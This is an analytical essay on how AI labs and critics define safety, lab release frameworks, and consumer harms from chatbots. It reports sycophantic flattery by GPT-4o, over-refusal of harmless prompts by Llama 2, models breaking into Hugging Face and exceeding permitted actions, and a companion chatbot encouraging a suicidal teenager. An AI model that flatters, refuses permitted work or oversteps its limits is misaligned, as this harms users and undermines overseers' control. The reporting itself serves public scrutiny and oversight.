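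Meta's clearest definition comes from Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 open letter in favour of open-source AI. He distinguished intentional harm, where a bad actor uses a model to hurt people, from unintentional harm, in which he included both bad health advice and a system that pursues its goals at humanity's expense. The widower's injury would be unintentional by this definition, although the warm manner and closing questions that led to it were deliberate.

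When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he offered a theory of how to make AI safe more than a definition of safety. He argued that the safest AI would be the one most curious about the universe, since it would find humanity too interesting to eliminate. The company's later safety framework deals with malicious use and loss of control. A chatbot could be curious, truthful and under its makers' control and still do what this one did to the widower.

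In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied pages from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company. The 75 documents, collected by July 2025, consisted of 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages. They read the documents using critical discourse analysis, a close study of how wording builds authority and makes particular arrangements seem natural.

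An analysis of AI companies' documents found a lot about responsibility and little about accountability, defined as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies describe safety as a responsibility they share with governments, civil society and users. Google warns that users may trust a system more than they should. It also advises governments to be cautious about liability, since the wrong rules might "stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". Anthropic wants regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Someone harmed by a product could learn from these documents that users share responsibility for safety, but would have more trouble finding out who is accountable for the harm.

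The companies also compare their work to nuclear power and aviation. De and colleagues think the comparison helps legitimise the companies' authority. The comparison fits poorly with the companies' requests for light regulation, because a nuclear regulator can order a plant to shut down.

De and colleagues had no comparison group, which limits how much one can build on their study. Carmakers and drug companies probably don't use their websites to explain who should pay when a product hurts someone either, and their lawyers would object if they tried, so the silence on accountability may be ordinary corporate caution. The sample also mixes periods, since one of the OpenAI pages they quote still describes GPT-4 as the company's latest model. The researchers acknowledge that their readings are interpretive, cover only public documents from three firms, and can't be generalised. The study does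 show fairly well that a reader can go through dozens of official pages about safety without learning where to take a complaint.

### Safety in the whole system

Engineers who specialise in accidents have a different objection, that the labs and their advisers look for safety in the wrong place. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, made this case in February 2025, about a week after 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*. Dobbe (2025) starts from the report's glossary, which defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs" and includes dangerous information and costly malfunctions among its examples. The glossary defines a "system" as one or more models plus parts such as an interface and filters, leaving out the person using them.

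The widower's chatbot is safe on that definition, because a reviewer could read every message it sent him and find none harmful. Dobbe follows the American engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a property of a whole system in use, including the people, the organisation and the rules around the software. A model by itself can be tested only for reliability, meaning how consistently it does what its makers want.

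Dobbe argues that a system can be reliable without being safe. When someone uses face recognition to find people they want to harm, it is more dangerous to those people if it works perfectly. A system can also be safe without being reliable. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes, so a bad forecast rarely leads to an accident. The widower's chatbot is a reliable component in an unsafe system, and making it more reliable would probably make the system less safe.

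He also objects to the phrase "unintended harm". The report says serious risks can arise even when users intend no harm, and Dobbe asks why the users' intentions should be the ones that matter. Once developers know that a problem arises in ordinary use, they can foresee it and are responsible for preventing it. Otherwise the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Dobbe's argument is close to the rule in product law that a maker must plan for foreseeable use, and it makes Zuckerberg's "unintentional" category less reassuring.

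Dobbe goes further than product law. He thinks a company can't call a model safe without saying where and how people will use it, and he concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. That is a problem for anyone selling one chatbot for every purpose. For safety-critical work, he would often prefer simpler systems that engineers can analyse. He wrote quickly, and he grants that the report recommends system safety, though only in its third part. A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the system. The widower's bereavement and the state of his choir were part of what happened to him, but no chatbot company can manage those.

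In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "loss", the outcome designers want to prevent, from a "hazard", a state of the system that can lead to it. If a widower becomes isolated while using a chatbot, his isolation is the loss. The hazard might be a pattern of four-hour sessions every night with a user who has stopped mentioning other people. The company can't cure his loneliness, but it can see that pattern and redesign what encourages it, for instance by stopping the chatbot from ending its replies with questions late in the evening.

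The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). Carmakers had blamed crashes on reckless drivers, poor policing and bad roads, and Nader argued that the design of the cars was also to blame. "AUC" stands for "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model performs on a test. Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, think AI developers now treat such scores the way carmakers treated driver education, as a reason not to look for other sources of harm. They argue that many accidents happen when everything works as its designers intended.

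Several of their cases apply directly to chatbots. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX aircraft had already performed well on a military tanker, but the subsystem worked differently on the new plane, pilots did not learn of the differences, and fatal crashes followed. A lab that tests a model in one product and then puts it into another takes a similar risk. American health services used a program to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its developers worried about racial bias, yet they used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the program underestimated their needs. A chatbot company that treats return visits as a sign that people are benefiting is also using a stand-in, one that would count the widower as a great success.

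They favour organisational remedies and want staff whose job is to imagine worst-case outcomes. They warn that such staff achieve little without independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over decisions. In experiments, a devil's advocate who is only playing a role has limited effect.

The paper's evidence is limited because its cases were chosen for having gone wrong. Rushed schedules preceded Chernobyl, but they have also preceded many projects that didn't end in disaster, so a list of disasters can't show how much a rushed culture raises the odds of an accident. The paper also rejects the idea of risk "from AI" and concern about hypothetical future systems, which doesn't follow from the rest of its argument. If a model escaped its developers' control, that too would be an accident at a particular company, with its own deadlines and ignored warnings.

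Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, accuse the labs in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* of a more deliberate practice, "safety revisionism", which keeps the vocabulary of safety engineering but changes what the words mean. They use the international definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable before anyone can call a system safe. They take their model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy the experts should estimate the risk and leave the decision to others.

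Engineers also put figures on individual protections. A standard scale grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest of its four levels, a function fails between one time in ten and one in a hundred, and at the highest, between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand. Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable behind the labs' claims. One of their examples is the "safety case", which in older industries is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set targets, when the limit should be set first and the safety case should show that the system meets it. "Red-teaming", too, once meant staging an attack on a whole organisation to test whether it would detect the attack and respond.

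Their examples are military, and the argument is strongest there, because defence buyers may take the familiar words as a sign that a system meets the familiar standards. It applies unevenly to consumer products. How many users in a million may end up like the widower, and who gets to decide, is a good question that none of the labs' definitions settles. But the scale was built for things like emergency shut-offs, which either work or fail when needed, and his eight months included no such moment. Their point that engineers must guard against hazards from a system's purpose, as well as from its failures, fits him exactly, because the chatbot's makers wanted people to come back and he did. They also complain that "alignment" research conflates safety with whether a system pursues the right purpose.

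### Safety as refusal

People who worry about extinction often have the opposite complaint to the critics in the previous section. They think the companies have changed the meaning of "safety" from preventing extinction to making AI polite.

Most people first encountered "AI safety" when a chatbot refused to answer a question. The refusals were often silly. XSTest, a 2023 paper by Paul Röttger and colleagues, includes 250 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Users came to associate safety with prim chatbots, and a developer could appear to have done safety work by teaching a model to avoid swear words and politics, though such training has little bearing on whether a much more capable system would obey anyone.

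Some researchers responded by changing the name. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began saying "AI notkilleveryoneism", a term too awkward for marketing. "Existential safety" is a more formal alternative that predates the dispute over refusals. Andrew Critch and David Krueger used it in the title of a 2020 research agenda. Critch's reason was that in everyday English "safety" covers all sorts of risks, of which extinction is an extreme case. Chatbots later made the need for a separate term more urgent.

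Governments have also changed how they use the word. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same month the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and that winning would take things like "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. They blame alignment researchers for letting the word's meaning drift so far from its origins that a politician could say this.

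The most direct reply to OpenAI's definition from this side came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* disputes the claim that gradual progress makes learning from releases a sound method. OpenAI expects that the world after artificial general intelligence will probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, and that the transformation will start within a few years. MIRI finds this forecast reasonable but objects that "predictability alone doesn't make the situation safer" if the predicted outcome is chaos.

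MIRI is not particularly concerned with the widower's case, but it objects, as his family would, to OpenAI releasing a system in order to find out what it does. Unlike the family, MIRI fears that a release could kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from the mistake.

The complaint that labs think only about catastrophe and the complaint that they think only about politeness can both be partly right, since large labs do some work on each. A lab's staff can test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and they can train it not to say anything offensive, but in both cases they mostly inspect single answers. What happened to the widower built up over months of pleasant answers, so both kinds of work could miss it, even at a company that did both well.

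### Should the word cover every harm?

One option is a single definition that covers all harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This would include research on the widower's case, face recognition errors, bioweapons and machines that resist being switched off.

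Many safety researchers would say they already define AI safety broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that people can accept one definition and apply another. They cite how researchers and organisations describe the field. For example, the Wikipedia article on AI safety begins with harm in general, then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Others treat "AI safety" and "AGI safety" as the same thing, which excludes anything about existing systems.

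They then ask which definition would be best to have. They say a good definition should explain what unites the work everyone already counts as AI safety, and adopting it should help reduce harm.

They argue that a definition limited to future catastrophes doesn't unify the field well, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Present and future risks are also connected. For example, the text that language models learn from leads them to produce both hate speech and bomb instructions. They reject limiting the field to safety engineering because that would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, as well as proposals to license large models. They think a definition broader than harm reduction would leave the field with nothing to unify it.

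To test the definitions in practice, they imagine research communities that follow each one. A community that limits itself to catastrophe, or to engineering methods, will automatically pass over some projects that would reduce harm, and politicians who consult it won't hear from some of the people who know most. A community that judges every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent won't exclude those projects or people. They acknowledge that work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority, but say it would still come first if it turned out to prevent the most harm, which they doubt. They conclude, among other things, that labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

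The argument is persuasive about the connections between risks, but it makes ranking projects sound easier than it is. Judging a project by how much harm it prevents requires comparing a small, disputed chance of disaster with loneliness among many people, and the definition provides no common unit for this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that work on existing systems is much easier to do and assess. A funder who took the advice literally might therefore drift towards projects that can show results and neglect research on harms that haven't happened yet, creating the opposite blind spot.

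Harding and Kirk-Giannini share the critics' worry about narrow definitions, but their own is so wide that a company could count spam filters as safety spending, making that spending even harder for the public to interpret. Their definition also depends on researchers' aims, so a lab that sincerely trains a more powerful model in order to study how to control it would seem to be doing AI safety research, as OpenAI would say. The definition therefore won't help critics who want the word "safety" to separate caution from ordinary product development.

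Much of this dispute could be resolved by dividing AI safety into subfields. Medicine covers all disease and still has cardiologists, and nobody takes their specialty to mean that other diseases don't matter. Harding and Kirk-Giannini disagree because they think a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its label, would still decide who gets published and who gets consulted. That may be true, but they support it with reasoning about how disciplines work, not with evidence that a named subfield has kept anyone out. The public would also learn more from a company that had to report its safety spending by subfield than from one that reported a single figure.

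They also say that their definition doesn't cover everything. It excludes questions about who has legitimate power over AI, and openness that people value for its own sake. It also mostly excludes accountability, because the main aim of accountability is justice for people whom AI has already harmed. So a study of how to stop chatbots from making lonely people dependent would be AI safety research, but working out what the company owes a user it has already harmed this way mostly would not.

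## How companies test for safety before a release

Critics of how labs define safety expect a company to test only for the harms its definition covers. Labs publish enough about their testing to check much of this claim. A company can measure how attached people become to its chatbot, publish the figure and launch anyway, so it helps to distinguish tests that a company only reports from release gates, which are tests whose results can stop a release.

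The best-documented pre-release checks are in the labs' safety frameworks. In these published policies, a company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and says what it will do if a model has them.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI issued a trial version of its framework in December 2023 and a second version on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", a bar it sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Within that limit the company tracks three capabilities, each with a High and a Critical threshold:

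- **Biology and chemistry.** A model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention.
- **Cybersecurity.** A model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems on its own, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.
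- **AI self-improvement.** A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months.

When a model reaches High in any category, OpenAI has to tighten security around it. If the category is biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misuse before it gives outsiders access. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and is supposed to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

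OpenAI first decides whether the framework applies to a launch. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, AI agents that substantially extend these models' abilities, and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Staff then run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can rule on whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm might still happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.

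The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He can accept the remaining risk, and he can act without waiting for the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a launch warrants them.

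Everyone who decides belongs to the company or its board, and their standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This standard has no numerical threshold, unlike the nuclear limit that Khlaaf and Myers West use as their model. OpenAI may also relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without one, but it has to say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk doesn't rise much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post by a researcher, adds that the framework barely describes the tests, so readers have to look for them in system cards.

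These gates have still disrupted OpenAI's work. In August 2026 it concluded that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company paused work on Astra, suspended one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20 per cent more computing. Critics argued in 2023 that the labs gave up almost nothing by talking about future systems, an argument that is harder to make about 2026. However, the monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what that model could do.

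On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI released it two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. The 2025 framework had said the company expected to update its rules before any model reached that threshold, but OpenAI announced the rewrite after it suspected that one already had.

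None of these tests would have caught what happened to the widower in the previous section. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, and his case fails at least one of them. The risk has to be plausible, which his is, and measurable, and OpenAI has since written a test for emotional reliance. It has to be severe, which would mean counting thousands of people like him together. It has to be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, but lonely people could already become attached to simpler companion apps by then. Finally, the harm has to be "instantaneous or irremediable", but his developed over eight months, and OpenAI could have changed the chatbot at any time during that period.

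The last criterion is a reasonable way to choose which dangers need preparation years ahead, since slow harms leave time to react, but it assumes that somebody is watching for them. OpenAI says in a footnote that its wider "safety stack" covers many risks below the framework's bar. Whether the widower has any protection depends on the rest of that stack.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

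Anthropic calls its equivalent the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as voluntary and aimed at catastrophic risks when it introduced version 3.0. Earlier versions set a firm condition for training and deploying models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, repeated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in practice this meant Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

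Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, centers on a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, with rules for external review. A separate appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and said the old text had plainly read as unconditional. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers. OpenAI's framework gives no outside body a comparable power.

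Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published policies of the same kind. The table gives a dated version of each, because the companies revise them often.

| Company and policy | Risks it covers | Could injuries to individual users stop a release under it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Catastrophic risks, such as mass-casualty weapons and automated AI research | No |
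| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that undermine human control | Only if a model's manipulation could do severe harm on a large scale |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | No |

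The critics are therefore right about the frameworks, because a company can fully comply with any of them without checking how its chatbot affects ordinary users. The table doesn't prove that consumer harms never stop a release, because a company may have other release requirements outside its framework.

GovAI says the frameworks also served as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's duties in California and Europe, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars in losses, "arising from a single incident". That threshold is much lower than thousands of deaths. But if more than 50 users died after separate conversations over a year, their deaths would be hard to call a single incident.

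### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion, a category OpenAI used to track, came closer to consumer harm. It was part of the company's 2023 trial framework. OpenAI said that under the framework's rules, only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards could be released. On paper, this barred the release of a model that was too good at changing people's minds. The Critical level for persuasion described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

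Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI explained that the framework now covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

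*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) said in its headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That goes a little further than what the company wrote, since it promised to handle the problem through restrictions on campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures apply to a product that people are already using, whereas a persuasion score could once have delayed the launch.

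Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society's share of the work doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. The company also didn't say which of its criteria persuasion fails to meet. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could surely hurt thousands of people, so severity of harm is an odd reason to exclude persuasion. OpenAI would have had a better case if it had said that such harm spreads gradually and is hard to measure.

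Persuasion could be measured, however. OpenAI had published persuasion tests for earlier models, including one that compared a model's arguments with people's replies on a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

Manipulation returned in 2026 as one of four risks in OpenAI's legal framework, but without a threshold that could block a release. It covers influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers for manipulation, though it does for weapons and cyberattacks. The company argues that monitoring after launch may suit these risks better than testing before it. That is reasonable for propaganda campaigns, which involve many accounts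 acting together and may not show up when staff question a model in private. It is less convincing for a chatbot that leads one user at a time into bad decisions.

The old category mainly covered politics and propaganda, and it probably wouldn't have caught the widower's case either. But in explaining the removal, OpenAI also says that it continues to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional well-being. Ten days after the date on that document, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

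### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The one it completed on 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them at the expense of the truth or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

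The problem came from how OpenAI trains the model to write answers that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, since people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. It adds that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse.

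The update went through OpenAI's normal checks. Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small number of real users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI compares versions in such trials by thumbs-up ratings, by which of two answers people prefer and by how much they use the product, so a widower who talked to the chatbot for four hours a night would count in the update's favour.

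Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They weren't looking for sycophancy, and several were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this work part of the launch process.

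The company then decided to launch because test results were good and users were happy, even though some of its testers were uneasy. It later called this decision "the wrong call."

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering version was therefore ChatGPT's main model for roughly four days.

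According to the same document, OpenAI's "blocking" safety tests, which could stop a launch, at the time dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Its tests for false statements and deception had mostly served "to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". The update probably didn't fall under the Preparedness Framework, since it changed the model's manner with no reported jump in capability.

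OpenAI's own account is good evidence that its release checks were weaker for consumer harm than for weapons, though it supports a slightly different charge from the one critics usually make. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, already included a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI had not turned that rule into a test that could block a release. The account also gives no sign that work on weapons had taken staff away from work on flattery. The pressure towards flattery came from users, whose approval OpenAI had just added to the training.

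OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and false statements as reasons to block a launch, even when it had only rough measurements or testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check the announcements, but they can't easily tell whether testers' concerns have held up a launch since, because companies have little reason to publicise launches that never happened.

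### Emotional reliance joins the tests

Outside the framework, OpenAI has several protections for ChatGPT's users. Its usage policies prohibit certain uses of the product, but they don't help the widower, who broke no rule. The Model Spec sets out how the model should behave. System cards report tests of whether it produces forbidden content, and after launch the company watches for misuse and adjusts the product.

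Companies make some adjustments without releasing a new model. In 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon begin sending conversations that show signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. It also added gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Measures like these reach people quickly, but only after the company notices a problem.

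In August 2025, while the parents of a teenager who had killed himself were suing OpenAI, the company's post *Helping people when they need it most* reported that its new default model, GPT-5, gave at least 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. It listed long conversations among the areas where safeguards needed strengthening, because the safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges.

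Then, in October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide would join suicide and self-harm in its standard safety tests. The company had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on an update to the default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the share of answers that stayed within its policies before and after the update:

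| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, user shows intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports a rise from 77 to 91 per cent on suicide-related prompts in a separate comparison. OpenAI says unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80 per cent overall.

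The August model's low scores are the most informative. OpenAI wrote the tests for emotional reliance and mental health for the October update, so millions of people were using the August model before OpenAI had these scores. On prompts designed to be difficult, that model broke the mental-health policy nearly three times out of four. The earlier claim that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o could still be true, because both models could have done poorly.

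The high October scores deserve more caution. OpenAI wrote the policies, built the test, trained the model and chose the AI models that graded the answers. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic and that the tests may change. Each score also measures whether answers contain something the policy forbids, so the test would catch a chatbot telling the widower it was the only friend he needed, but could easily miss months of warm, acceptable replies that each ended with another question.

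According to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had around 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people. These figures count signs in conversations, and the users may have been unwell or lonely before they used ChatGPT. If one in a hundred of the emotionally reliant users eventually suffered grave harm, that would be 12,000 people, more than the framework's figure for severe harm. OpenAI's estimates don't show the real proportion.

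The new tests address the critics' complaint, whatever OpenAI's reasons for adding them, and the company included them again in the system card for its next model, GPT-5.1, in November 2025. But it published the scores without a pass mark, so a reader can't tell what score on emotional reliance would have stopped the release of the October model, or whether any would have. By contrast, OpenAI has described in advance what a model has to do to trigger extra safeguards for weapons and cyberattacks.

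In 2026 the emphasis was clearly on dangers other than harm to consumers. The safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists the model's skill at breaking into computer systems first. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's approach to released models as protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale". Those priorities were sensible, since OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company that summer. They have also produced a release check on how a model behaves, rather than on what it is capable of. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do.

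So OpenAI can stop a launch because of how a model behaves, as it promised after the GPT-4o episode. In this case an agent had gone beyond its instructions, which is a very different problem from a chatbot so pleasant that people struggle to stop using it. The main written standard for the chatbot problem is still the Model Spec, which OpenAI reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to the company, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. OpenAI kept selling those models while it looked for better ways to train them.

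## Harms linked to chatbots and image generators on sale

Critics who accuse AI companies of using safety talk as cover for harmful products rely mainly on four real cases. Two American teenagers killed themselves after confiding in chatbots for months. Meta wrote rules that let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of strangers so that they appeared undressed.

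The evidence varies considerably by case. The boys' families have transcripts, so the dispute in those cases is mostly about what caused the deaths. Meta's document proves what the company permitted but doesn't identify an injured child. In Grok's case, the injury was the pictures themselves, which were public.

### Character.AI and Sewell Setzer

Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI, an app where people create and talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or companions. Carlton (2025) writes in *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions* that the company marketed characters meant to "feel alive". Above each chat, the app displayed a reminder that everything the characters said was made up.

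Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Her complaint said he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after Daenerys Targaryen, a *Game of Thrones* character, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). She alleged that the relationship led him to withdraw from his family, and that Character.AI neither told her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Court documents show that he was messaging the bot in the moments before he died and that it encouraged him to "come home" to it, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). Garcia also alleged that chatbots on the app had posed as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, according to IBTimes UK's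 *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

The notice above the chat could correct a user who mistook a character for a person, but the danger was attachment, which doesn't depend on that mistake. People cry at films they know are fiction, and a boy can know that a character is made up and still want to talk to nobody else.

Character.AI denied the allegations and said it took safety seriously. It also argued that the claims violated free speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. That autumn, about twenty months after Sewell's death, the company said it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others, from New York, Colorado and Texas. The families had also sued Google because it had paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's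 technology and had hired both founders. The parties reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to a filing in the Florida case quoted in Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, and did not disclose the terms.

The case settled before a jury heard the evidence, so no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, so the settlement doesn't show that it did. The case does show fairly well that the app would carry on intense romantic conversations with a 14-year-old, and that its maker could have excluded minors from such conversations but for a long time did not.

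Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Character.AI's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A new company, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for the app, its AI models and the chat histories of its adult users. A Delaware court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

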